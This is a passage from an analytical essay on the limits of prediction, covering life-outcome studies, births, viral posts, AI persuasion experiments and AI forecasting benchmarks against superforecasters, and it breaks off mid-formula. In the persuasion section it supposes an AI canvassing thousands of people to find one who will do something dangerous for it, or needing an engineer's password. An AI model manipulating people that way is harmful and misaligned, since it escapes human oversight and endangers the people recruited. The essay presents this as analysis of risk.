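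They divide the expected squared error of a prediction into two parts:

E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E(Y | X))²].

Here X is everything in a child's record, Y is the child's grade average, and f(X) is the prediction. The first part measures how much the grade averages of children with identical records differ from one another. The second measures how far the prediction is from the average for those children. Suppose two children with identical records have grade averages of 2.5 and 3.5, and a model predicts 2.8 for both. The average squared error is 0.29, of which 0.25 comes from the difference between the children and 0.04 from predicting 2.8 when their average is 3.0.

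Lundberg and colleagues call the first part irreducible because no method could remove it using those records, though better records might. Their interviews include examples of both kinds.

A girl given the pseudonym Bella had a happy early childhood. Then her father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and Bella eventually dropped out of school. Her records ended at age nine, before her father's death, which may have been impossible to foresee. A boy called Charles had a grade average of 1.75 instead of the predicted 3.15, because he spent one term attending online school from the basement, where he played video games. His grades recovered after his mother put a stop to it.

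Other surprises came from facts that someone could have recorded. Lola did better than predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school each morning and her grandparents had helped her into a better school. Hennessey did much worse than predicted. At age nine she had said she was "not very close" to her mother. That was the lowest answer available, and it didn't show how bad their relationship was.

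No short list of extra questions would have captured all this, because different things mattered in different families. Collecting more variables also makes learning harder. Even if each of the 12,942 variables had only two possible values, there would be 2^12,942 possible records, so a model could never learn from experience what usually happens to children with each record. A superintelligence could partly get around this by using general knowledge of how families work, as a good social worker does, but someone would still need to tell it about the neighbour.

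*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) therefore argues that the contest supports the conclusion that predictions from the data typically available are likely to be poor, but doesn't show that lives are inherently unpredictable.

Different data can improve predictions about individuals. *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment* describes using language models to predict the cognitive ability and education of people born in Britain in 1958 from essays they wrote at age eleven. If a short school essay contains that much information, years of someone's private messages might contain far more.

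### Predicting deaths and births

Denmark and the Netherlands keep detailed official records on their whole populations, so researchers can test whether much more data would solve the problem. In *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives*, Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2023) trained a model called life2vec on Danish records from 2008 to 2015. The model treats a life as a text, with each diagnosis, job or change of income as a short sentence, and learns which events tend to follow which.

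The researchers used life2vec to predict which people aged 30 to 55 would die in the following four years. On a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.41, 11 percent better than the other methods they tried. It also predicted people's answers to questions about how outgoing they were, though only a little better than an older kind of neural network. Savcisens and colleagues say this shows that accurate individual predictions are possible. Although 0.41 is well above guessing, the model still missed many deaths.

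A more recent contest measured how much of the remaining error comes from chance. In *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026), 147 researchers tried to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some used official records with about four million people to learn from. Others used a survey that also asked people whether they intended to have children, but had known outcomes for only 987 people.

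The contest used a score called F1, which is high only if a model finds most of the people who have a child and raises few false alarms. A perfect score is 1.

| Method | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Best model using official records | 0.59 |
| Simple model using only people's stated intentions | 0.64 |
| Best model using the survey | 0.76 |
| Estimated ceiling for the survey | 0.86 to 0.94 |

The scores for the two data sources aren't strictly comparable, because births were more common in the survey sample. But the best survey model also made smaller errors than the official-records model when both made predictions for the same people. Asking people about their plans was therefore more useful for predicting births than millions of official records. A version of life2vec and a large language model, both adapted to the official records, scored 0.57, slightly below a standard method.

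To estimate the ceiling on predictability, Sivak and colleagues simulated a population in which everyone knew whether they wanted a child and acted on it. Chance affected only how long conception took, whether the pregnancy ended in a birth, and whether contraception failed. To have a baby within three years, a couple must conceive within about 27 months. A couple with a 5 percent chance of conceiving each month has a one in four chance of missing that deadline, and no survey could reveal which couples would miss it.

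The best survey model closed roughly half the gap between the simple intentions model and this ceiling. Health records or genetic data could probably close some of the rest. However, the simulation left out most of the chance events that affect whether people have children, such as separations and lost jobs, so the real ceiling is probably lower. More data of the same kind would do little, since predictions from the official records improved only marginally beyond about 100,000 people.

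### Why some posts become popular

Popularity adds another source of chance, because people copy each other. In 2006 Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts set up a website where visitors could listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. They divided the visitors into groups, and each group could see only its own download counts. One song came first in one group and fortieth in another. The songs were the same in every group, so even someone who knew their quality perfectly couldn't have predicted these ranks from it.

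Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, turn this idea into a formula. Let F be the variance in success that remains among items of equal quality, as a share of the total variance. The highest possible R² for a forecast made in advance is then

1 − F.

If equally good posts vary 60 percent as much as posts in general, no forecaster can score above 0.4.

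In one study, researchers tried to predict how many times people would share a post on Twitter. Their best model used an exceptional amount of data, including how widely identical content had spread before, but it explained less than half of the variance. In simulations, a forecaster who knew everything about the network and the quality of each post could do much better. But small errors in judging quality removed most of this advantage.

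*Can Cascades be Predicted?* (2014) found that models predicted a post's further growth better the more data they had on its early spread. This helps someone who can react while the post is spreading, but it doesn't help anyone write a popular post.

Martin and colleagues also describe an earlier model that explained only about a third of the variance in popularity between individual posts. But when researchers grouped posts by their predicted popularity, the average prediction for each group almost exactly matched the average result.

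### Influence needs only averages

Advertisers and political campaigns rely on averages like these. Suppose a message raises each voter's chance of supporting a proposal from 50 to 53 percent. Nobody could tell which voters it had persuaded. But if a million people received it, it would produce about 30,000 extra votes, while chance would typically change the total by only about 500. A campaign could find such a message by trial and error, because comparing about 4,350 people who had seen it with the same number who hadn't would usually be enough to detect the effect.

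In 2025 several groups measured how well AI can persuade people in conversation. One of the largest studies was *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published in *Science*. It tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 participants in Britain. Participants discussed an issue with a model that argued for one side, then rated their agreement with that side from 0 to 100.

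A conversation with one of OpenAI's leading models at the time changed people's ratings by about 10 points on average, compared with about 7 for a 200-word written message. A month later, roughly 40 percent of the conversation's effect remained.

Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one point. Larger models were more persuasive, but only by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. At that rate, a thousandfold increase would add about 5 points. Training a model specifically to persuade helped more, increasing the effect by up to 51 percent. Telling a model to use many facts and plenty of evidence increased it by 27 percent. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

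A smaller experiment by Francesco Salvi and colleagues found that tailoring made GPT-4 more persuasive. In the experiment, 900 people debated online, some against each other and some against GPT-4. Without personal information, GPT-4 was about as persuasive as a human opponent. When it had basic facts such as the other person's age, education and politics, it was more persuasive than a human opponent in 64 percent of the debates where the two were not equally persuasive. The British experiments were much larger, so they are better evidence that tailoring usually adds little. However, all of these experiments used only a few facts about each person, so they don't show what a system could do with years of private messages.

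Firm opinions are harder to change. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–AI Dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues had AI models argue for candidates in real elections. Before the 2024 American election, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Similar conversations in Canada and Poland moved opposing voters about 10 points towards the model's candidate.

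### Persuading people against their own interests

Participants lose nothing by changing an opinion, so these results may be weak evidence about whether AI could persuade someone to do something harmful or dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be much better than trained people at persuading someone to act against their own interests. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they criticise earlier tests in which participants risked nothing, or at most gave a £20 bonus to charity, which many people would do willingly.

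Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, are also sceptical about AI manipulation, as part of their wider case that intelligence has diminishing returns. They argue that being cleverer than a dog hardly helps a person get it to give up a bone. But a dog trainer can often get the bone by offering something better, and people are much easier than dogs to mislead about their own interests. Barak and Edelman themselves expect AI to surpass people at marketing, where a small average effect is enough.

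Participants did have money at stake in a 2025 experiment by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, who paid them for correct answers in an online quiz while a persuader tried to influence them by chat. The persuader was either Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another person, who could earn a bonus for succeeding. When the persuader argued for a wrong answer, participants chose it about 46 percent of the time with Claude and 35 percent with a human.

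This result counts against the idea that ordinary people are already nearly as persuasive as it is possible to be. It doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because the human persuaders had no special training. The participants also lost only small sums and didn't know they were acting against their interests. Claude's advantage shrank as the quiz went on, perhaps because participants got used to its style. But AI models have improved greatly since then, and no experiment has compared the best of them with professional negotiators or con artists with high stakes.

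To estimate how far a person can be influenced, AI Impacts suggests looking at the most effective brainwashing humans have managed, and suspects the limit is fairly low. Fraud is another useful comparison. Americans reported losing more than $12 billion to it in 2024, according to the Federal Trade Commission. Most people ignore fraudulent messages, but fraudsters can make money by sending enough of them.

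An AI could use the same approach if it needed help from any one of many people. Suppose only one person in a thousand would agree to do something dangerous for it. If it asked 5,000 people, it would have a better than 99 percent chance of finding at least one who would agree. But thousands would refuse, and any of them might report it. The AI also couldn't use this approach if it needed one particular person, such as the only engineer with a certain password.

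## Have AI forecasters reached the limit of what can be known about world events?

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at geopolitical forecasting or persuasion. The prediction is easier to test for forecasting, because the outcomes are soon known and anyone can score the forecasts.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that most of the error left in people's forecasts of world events comes from chance, especially when people work in teams with simple software tools. They admit that their prediction is a little vague. Human forecasters have small, well-known faults, such as being slightly too confident, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't say whether an AI that outperformed people only by avoiding these faults would count against their prediction.

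The AI Futures Project doubts that people have reached the limit. It compares Narayanan and Kapoor to someone who learns that the fastest human runs at 25 miles per hour and concludes that this must also be the speed of light. The group argues that evolution didn't select our ancestors for good Brier scores, so it would be a coincidence if it had given us the best one possible. Human performance also varies with population and tools. The best forecaster in a city of a million will probably beat the best in a village of a hundred, and better tools raise the record further.

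The argument from evolution is weaker than it looks, because people didn't evolve to play tic-tac-toe either, and they play it perfectly. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument requires only that the gap between the best humans and the limit be small. The AI Futures Project partly concedes this, since it thinks forecasting is a well-chosen example and that the room for improvement "may not be very much".

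### Earlier human limits

People have been wrong about this limit before. Around 1985 the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting predictions from people who advised or commented on politics for a living, and by 2005 he had scored tens of thousands from 284 of these experts. On average they did little better than someone who gave every outcome equal odds, and worse than simple rules that projected recent trends.

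World politics is predictable enough for some people to be skilled at forecasting it. In 2011 an American intelligence agency started a forecasting tournament, and Tetlock's team recruited thousands of volunteers for it. The most accurate 2 percent, whom the team called superforecasters, mostly stayed ahead in later years, so their success wasn't just luck. They became even more accurate when they worked in teams.

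The AI Futures Project argues that past guesses about the limit would have been too low. Someone guessing in 1980 would have set it at the accuracy of professional pundits, in 2010 at that of individual superforecasters, and in 2020 at that of teams of superforecasters without software. But forecasts can keep improving as they approach a limit, so this history doesn't show how much more they can improve.

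Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Predict the Future* describes research in which Tetlock found that the combined predictions of several language models were about as accurate as those of a human crowd. The crowd wasn't made up of superforecasters, though, and the best humans remained well ahead of AI until recently.

### ForecastBench

An AI forecaster is usually an ordinary language model inside a program that makes it do research before it answers. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander asked a system from the company FutureSearch how likely Americans were to catch half as many colds by 2040. It took five minutes, cost $8, cited 212 sources, and gave a probability of 7 percent. A rival system gave 8.8 percent, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10 percent, depending on how she read the question.

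Nobody will know until 2040 whether these answers were any good, so researchers test AI forecasters on questions that events will settle sooner. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is the only large public test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Each round has 500 questions, half of each type:

- Dataset questions come from a computer program that fills in templates from regularly updated records, such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflicts. A typical one might ask whether a company's share price will be higher in a month.
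- Market questions come from forecasting sites and prediction markets, where people bet on events. A contract that pays $1 if an event happens and costs 36 cents implies a chance of about 36 percent.

Language models have an advantage on dataset questions because they can quickly look up how often a series has risen or fallen. Market questions more often concern unique events, which need more judgment.

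In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and has several models make forecasts. Another model then reads their reasoning and gives a final probability. If this system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap as large as the observed one would arise by chance 41 percent of the time. For the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was 14 to 16 percent.

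AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May. By July, 17 entries ranked above them in an early version of the dataset ranking, and Cassi's system had become the first named entry to rank above them on market questions. The Institute warns that the differences are small compared with the uncertainty, so the results are more consistent with equal accuracy than with an AI lead.

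### An old baseline and a visible price

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, replied in *Not So Fast* (2026) that the superforecasters had stopped competing two years earlier. All their predictions date from July 2024. They worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although much of their accuracy comes from discussion and updating. To compare them with today's AI systems, the Institute has to adjust statistically for the difficulty of the questions, and it accepts that this becomes less reliable with time. It plans a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

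On market questions, the adjustment subtracts the market price's squared error from the forecaster's. This assumes that the price was as hard to beat in 2024 as in 2026. Prediction markets are much larger now than in 2024, and AI systems trade on them, so beating the price by the same margin may take more skill. If so, the 2024 baseline makes the AI systems look worse than they are. Good Judgment's complaint about solitary superforecasters implies a bias in the opposite direction, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

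Good Judgment also suspects that some AI systems mostly copy. ForecastBench gives forecasters the market's price from ten days before the forecast is due, and the predictions of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked out what copying would earn. ForecastBench converts each forecaster's adjusted Brier score, B, into an index,

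100 × (1 − √B),

on which 100 is perfect and answering 50 percent to everything scores 50. In August 2026 the scores on market questions were as follows:

| Forecaster | Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copies the price unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The test models got nearly all their apparent skill from the market price, and would have been more accurate if they had copied it exactly. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market. None was reliably better once Dominus allowed for a few of so many entries looking good by luck. But when tested on their own, Cassi's system and the superforecasters both beat the market by more than chance would easily explain.

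The superforecasters saw the price too, and one of them wrote that the current price of 36 percent seemed about right. So copying doesn't explain away the AI's parity with them. But because both had the price, ForecastBench mainly measures who can slightly improve on a good forecast that someone else has already made. About half of the market questions had prices within five points of 0 or 100 percent, which left little room for improvement. The scores are weaker evidence of forecasting skill on questions that nobody has bet on yet, which are often the ones a government or company most needs answered.

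Good Judgment points to a *Financial Times* test of forecasts of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. An AI forecaster, which by its own account relied heavily on market prices, did about as well as the market, and superforecasters did better than both. Before the September 2025 rate cut, the superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100 percent and the market put it in the low 90s, while the AI's estimate fell below 90 percent before catching up. But the Federal Reserve makes only eight such decisions a year, so the test covered little more than a dozen.

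A similar caution applies to Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026). Across 16 races, the superforecasters' forecasts from the day before the election had a Brier score of 0.086, compared with 0.101 for the prediction market Polymarket. (These scores assume that the Democrat won a close race in Alaska. If the Republican won, the superforecasters' lead is slightly larger.) The superforecasters gave the Democrat a higher chance than Polymarket did in Iowa (52 percent against 43), Ohio (85 against 74) and Michigan (84 against 75). All three Democrats won, and these races account for nearly three-quarters of the gap, so anyone a little more optimistic about Democrats than the market would have beaten it as well.

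### Bots against professionals

The forecasting site Metaculus runs a fairer contest, described in *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026), in which people and AI systems, or bots, answer the same questions in the same week. Ten professional forecasters, chosen for their records on the site, had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another. The bots had only the last hour and a half and couldn't see the professionals' answers. The bot team consisted of the ten bots that did best on a separate set of questions. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

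If the bot team gave probability b to the outcome that occurred and the professionals gave it probability h, the bots' head-to-head score for the question was

100 × ln(b/h).

A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The last column of this table illustrates each season's average score by showing the probability the bots would have given to an outcome that occurred, had the professionals given it 60 percent.

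| Season | Bots' average score | 95% confidence interval | Bots' probability when professionals said 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 53.6% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 54.9% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 50.3% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 49.1% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 59.3% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | not significant (p = 0.935) | 59.8% |

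The summer result comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). Its p-value of 0.935 means that two equally good teams would show a gap at least this large in about 94 of 100 seasons. The bots had not clearly gained on the professionals over the first four seasons, but they closed nearly the whole gap by early 2026.

The bots still trail the professionals in some respects. When Wilson ranked everyone individually, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring. In the spring the professionals were also more accurate on 64 percent of the questions, and the overall result was close only because the bots tended to win by larger margins. The bots did better than the professionals on questions that asked for a number, such as the price of petrol in April, and slightly worse on yes-or-no questions. These differences are each based on a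 few dozen questions, so they may not last.

Bots also compete in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to everyone. On 20 August 2026 they held five of the top ten places in the summer contest, including first. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) treats this more as an exhibition match than a strict test. De Neufville is an experienced forecaster who works with one of the AI companies. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that language models couldn't compete with the best humans on political questions, but now thinks they are close.

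By the end of 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction had held up in its first serious test. AI systems had matched a team of trained people who could share their reasoning, but hadn't meaningfully outperformed it. Most of the questions were about events a few weeks or months away, so the results show little about forecasts for the next decade.

### What a draw leaves open

If AI systems and the best human forecasters perform equally well, both may have reached the limit of what can be known, or they may just be equally skilled. Alexander calls forecasting a great test case for this reason. If AI systems reach the level of the best humans and then stop improving, he thinks Narayanan and Kapoor may turn out to be right about other skills as well. If the systems keep improving, people should expect the same in other skills. In July 2026 he thought the answer would be fairly clear within a year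 and decisive within two.

The change between the two 2026 seasons on Metaculus, from −1.25 to −0.26, is too small to show whether AI forecasters are still improving or have begun to level off.

There is some evidence that neither side has reached the limit. Suppose the professionals say 60 percent and the bots say 80. If the event happens, their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. Someone who split the difference and said 70 percent would have an error of only 0.09. In general, when two forecasters give probabilities q₁ and q₂, the squared error of their average is lower than the average of their squared errors by exactly

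(q₁ − q₂)² / 4,

whether or not the event happens. Two equally accurate forecasters who disagree can therefore always be beaten in the long run by someone who averages them, and nobody can beat a forecaster who is already at the limit. The spread of scores in the spring season suggests that the two Metaculus teams often differed by about as much as 60 percent differs from 50. Averaging would then improve the Brier score by roughly 0.0025. This is a very small gain, but it is only a lower bound on the headroom.

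Researchers have seen the same effect with market prices. Flahavan, in *AI Forecasting is Quietly Reaching Human Expert Level*, describes a system built by the investment firm Bridgewater that was less accurate than busy prediction markets. But its forecasts combined with the market price were more accurate than the price alone, so the price did not reflect everything that could be known.

AI forecasters also make mistakes that engineers can probably fix. De Neufville notes that they can't read some web pages that people can, and sometimes misapply probability, trust their own reasoning too much or miss connections. He takes the simpler faults as a sign that the systems aren't close to their limit. He also thinks he used to overrate intuitive judgment. People often rely on it because a full analysis would take too long, whereas an AI can do a week of his research in half an hour. To answer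 one question, an AI forecaster read election results in Amharic from the files of Ethiopia's electoral board.

Forecasters can be well calibrated without having reached the limit of what can be known. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, the events they give a 30 percent chance happen about 30 percent of the time. According to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), an analysis of about a million questions on four platforms found that the forecasts generally matched how often events happened, with systematic errors in some of the most consequential areas. But calibration is possible with almost no knowledge. About a third of the questions in Metaculus's spring tournament for bots had the answer yes, so someone who answered 33 percent to every yes-or-no question would have been well calibrated without learning anything about them.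 Their Brier score would have been about 0.22, hardly better than the 0.25 from always answering 50 percent.

### The case that the ceiling is near

A 2010 study by Sharad Goel, Daniel Reeves and colleagues supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view. It compared prediction markets with simple statistical models. The model for American football used only home advantage and each team's win-loss record. The model for films used only the number of screens that would show the film and how often people had searched for it online. The markets could draw on the knowledge of thousands of bettors, yet their typical error was only about 3 percent smaller than the models' for football and 6 percent smaller for films.

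Reeves has since argued that such simple models may already be close to the best anyone can do. If a few obvious facts provide almost all the accuracy available, a more intelligent forecaster could do only slightly better.

Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top* (2026) that the percentages make the markets' lead seem smaller than it was. An even simpler football model, which used only which team was playing at home, did 0.8 percentage points worse than the one that also used the teams' records. The market did 0.4 points better than the model with records. The bettors therefore added half as much accuracy as the teams' records did, which is a substantial gain.

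He also argues that sport is a poor guide to world events because leagues try to make games unpredictable. They limit what teams can spend on salaries and give the weakest teams the first choice of new players. Goel, Reeves and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They looked separately at games between a winning team and a losing one, and the market was still only slightly more accurate, with an error of 13.0 points against 13.5 for the model that used the teams' records. Alexander remains unconvinced, because professional forecasters on Metaculus beat always saying 50 percent by 0.13 Brier points, while the sports markets beat it by only 0.04.

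That comparison shows that world events are easier to predict than football games, but not that more remains to be discovered about them. Many questions about world events are easy, such as Alexander's own example of whether the United States will bomb Canada next month. A forecaster who answers 1 percent does far better than one who says 50, but even a superintelligence could hardly improve on the 1 percent. On a scale where always saying 50 percent scores 0.25, the professionals score about 0.12, and the comparison doesn't show how much of that error is irreducible.

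A better reply is that people have beaten the markets by more than the markets beat the simple models. On the 57 market questions whose outcomes were known by August 2026, Dominus found that the superforecasters of 2024 had a Brier score of 0.083, compared with 0.100 for the market. Goel, Reeves and colleagues measured error by the square root of such a score, and by that measure the superforecasters' error was 9 percent smaller than the market's. With so few questions, the true difference could easily be smaller, but the result suggests that the market price was not the limit.

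### Three guesses at the ceiling

Alexander then tries to estimate the ceiling. He uses a scale on which an average person and the older model GPT-4 score about 0, the best AI forecasters about 30, professional forecasters about 35, and a perfect forecaster 100. He makes three guesses, which he calls anchors. For each, he assumes that the best possible AI will improve on people as much as some earlier advance improved on what came before it.

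For his lowest estimate, 56, he assumes that AI will gain as much on the best humans as the prediction markets of 2010 gained on simple models.

The next estimate uses Samotsvety, a team of exceptionally successful forecasters that he scores at up to 50. If the best possible AI beats Samotsvety by as much as Samotsvety beats ordinary professionals, it will score 65.

The highest estimate of the ceiling comes from a comparison with chess. Today's programs can give a top human an advantage of about 2.4 pawns and still play evenly. The estimate uses three pawns because the programs are still improving. Three pawns are worth about three times the gap between the world champion and an average grandmaster. If the gap between the best forecasters and perfect forecasting is likewise about three times the gap between Samotsvety and ordinary professionals, the ceiling is about 85.

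To show what these scores mean, Alexander imagines an event that will happen but that a prediction market gives a 50 percent chance. On average, the three hypothetical AI systems would give it a 54, 56 and 62 percent chance.

These numbers look disappointing, but an average of 62 percent can hide some very useful forecasts. Suppose an AI could sort the market's 50 percent events into two equal groups, and correctly give those in one group a 75 percent chance and those in the other a 25 percent chance. Three-quarters of the events that happened would come from the likelier group, so the AI's average confidence in them would be

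0.75 × 75 + 0.25 × 25 = 62.5 percent.

The same reasoning gives typical forecasts for the other two estimates:

| Basis for the estimate | Ceiling | Average confidence in events that happen | Typical forecasts where the market says 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markets' lead over simple models | 56 | 54% | 36% or 64% |
| Samotsvety's lead over professionals | 65 | 56% | 33% or 67% |
| Distance of top humans from perfect chess | 85 | 62% | 25% or 75% |

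On these evenly balanced questions, the Brier score would fall from 0.25 to about 0.23, 0.22 or 0.19. A general who learned that an attack had a 75 percent chance of success rather than 50 percent might well make a different decision. But one in four such attacks would still fail, and the AI couldn't predict which ones.

The estimates are very rough, as Alexander acknowledges. He calls some of his conversions between scales "napkin math" and used AI for part of the work. Samotsvety's score of 50 comes from the team's own account of its record, and a reviewer suggested that 40 would be more realistic. With that figure, Alexander's second estimate would fall from 65 to 45, and the one based on chess would also fall sharply. Chess is also a doubtful comparison because it involves no chance or hidden information. A perfect player could in principle know the result of every position, so the gap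 between human and perfect play is a poor guide to forecasting, where much of the error is irreducible.

Still, Alexander's question is more useful than asking whether the limit is "at" the human level, because even the best forecaster has bad days and even a perfect one can't foresee everything. He puts the chance that AI will go far beyond top humans at about 70 percent. The estimates also leave out the dangers, such as a new virus, that a better forecaster might notice before anyone had thought to ask about them.

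### Forecasts that can guide a decision

Someone choosing between plans needs to know how the outcome depends on their choice, not just what will probably happen. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of forecast that partly meet this need. A conditional forecast gives the chance of one event if another happens, such as the chance of a recession if the opposition wins the next election. A causal forecast gives the difference that the election result itself would make to that chance.

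These can have very different answers. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the economy will be weak on election day. If it is weak, the opposition has an 80 percent chance of winning, and there is a 60 percent chance of a recession the following year whoever wins. If it is strong, the opposition has a 40 percent chance of winning, and the chance of a recession is 10 percent whoever wins. The chance of a recession if the opposition wins is then

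(0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 43 percent.

If the government wins, the same calculation gives 23 percent. Both conditional forecasts are correct, but in this example the election result has no effect on the economy. The forecasts differ because a weak economy makes both an opposition victory and a recession more likely. A voter who compared them would wrongly think that the opposition was bad for the economy.

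To find the causal effect, a forecaster has to compare the two results while holding the state of the economy fixed. Here that gives a 35 percent chance of recession whoever wins. In reality, many other things could affect both the election and the economy, such as a war or a rise in oil prices. Ten such factors, each present or absent, give 2^10, or 1,024, combinations. No team of people would make that many forecasts for one decision, but an AI could do it for about $8,200 at the $8 that FutureSearch charged for its forecast about colds. At least one company already offers something like this, though nobody has studied how well it works. The method can still go wrong if the forecaster leaves out a factor that matters.

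Conditional forecasts are harder to score than ordinary ones, because a forecast about what will happen if the opposition wins can't be scored if the opposition loses. If the condition has only a one in ten chance, researchers need about ten times as many questions to learn the same amount. Causal forecasts are even harder to score, because nobody can observe what the economy would have done under the party that lost.

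About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they didn't fully understand what the questions meant. The researchers he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions. So an AI that matches those forecasters on ordinary questions may still be less useful to someone making a plan.

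The Institute is using Freeciv to score causal forecasts. Freeciv is a clone of *Civilization*, a strategy game in which players build rival empires. Researchers can save a game, ask an AI how likely one side is to win a war, and play on from the same point many times to see how often that side wins. They can also reload the game, change one decision, and play it many times again. The difference between the two sets of results is the true causal effect of that decision, which they can compare with the AI's forecast.

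Replaying the game many times from the same position could also give an estimate of an outcome's true probability, which nobody can observe for a real event. If one side wins 140 of 200 replays, its chance of winning from that position is about 70 percent. A forecaster who says 60 percent then has an expected Brier score of 0.21 + 0.01 = 0.22, and better forecasting could remove only the 0.01.

Real politics is far less orderly than a computer game, so skill at Freeciv may not carry over. The Institute's method depends on the weaker assumption that AI systems lose about as much accuracy in the game as in the real world when they move from ordinary forecasts to causal ones. That is plausible, but nobody has tested it.

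### Forecasting AI itself

Forecasters have often predicted AI progress poorly. In the summer of 2026, Alexander reports, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5 percent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematical problems, by the end of the year. An AI solved one in September.

The same problem appeared in a 2022 tournament, for which Hadshar gives figures in *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*. Superforecasters expected spending on the largest AI training runs to reach $35 million in 2024, but the research group Epoch AI estimated that it had already reached $60 million in 2023. They also expected spending to grow by only 6 to 11 percent a year, while Epoch used a range of 34 to 91 percent. Over six years, spending would nearly double at 11 percent a year and grow almost 50-fold at 91 percent.

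Opinions about AI forecasting itself were just as far apart. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* reports that the election forecaster Nate Silver expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two, which proved much closer.

Some forecasts of AI progress have been fairly accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers predictions of AI systems' scores on several standard tests by the end of 2025. The median forecast for a test of very hard mathematics was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7. For simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60 percent and the result was 72.6. The worst forecast, for a test of hacking skill, was 20 points too low. People seem to predict better when extending a measured trend by a few months than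 when judging whether AI will do something for the first time.

One reason for the failures may be that good forecasters have learned to expect little change. Sempere (2023) suggests in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* that they adapted to a period of fairly slow technological progress. Metaculus likewise instructs its own bots to put extra weight on the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. This advice improves scores in most fields but fails when something changes quickly.

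A forecaster can ignore the most important risk and still score almost perfectly over a lifetime. Sempere imagines a world with a 2 percent chance of a catastrophe each year, such as a pandemic. Until the catastrophe comes, which takes 50 years on average, a forecaster who correctly says 2 percent every year will have a slightly worse record than one who always says 0. Even then, their Brier scores barely differ. If the catastrophe happens once in 50 years, the forecaster who said 2 percent averages 0.0196 and the one who said 0 averages 0.0200, where lower is better.

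## What happens when others react to the prediction?

A good trader makes it harder for other traders to profit, because buying whatever is too cheap raises its price, whereas a good forecaster on Metaculus doesn't make the questions harder for the other contestants.

### Why patterns in markets disappear

Suppose a share has cost $100 every December and $104 every January for years. Anyone who notices can buy in December and sell a month later. But each purchase pushes the December price up, and each sale pushes the January price down. Once enough traders do this, the gap shrinks until it is no longer worth trading on, even though nothing about the company has changed.

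Knowledge at Wharton describes the efficient-market hypothesis as the claim that a share's price immediately reflects all available information. If that were exactly true, prices would move only in response to news that nobody could have foreseen. A superintelligence with the same information as everyone else would then pick shares no better than a beginner. Weather, by contrast, doesn't become harder to forecast when more people try.

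The economists Grossman and Stiglitz argued in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) that the efficient-market hypothesis can't be exactly true if information is costly. If prices reflected all information, nobody could earn back the cost of research, so nobody would do any. But then prices would reflect no information, and the first person to do research would make a profit.

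They proved this in a simple model. One part of a share's return is something traders can learn by paying a cost c, and the rest is unknowable. Traders who pay will buy when the news is good, which raises the price and gives other traders a hint. The hint is imperfect because the number of shares for sale also varies at random. More traders pay for research until the extra profit only just covers its cost. At that point,

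Var(return | price) / Var(return | research) = e^(2ac),

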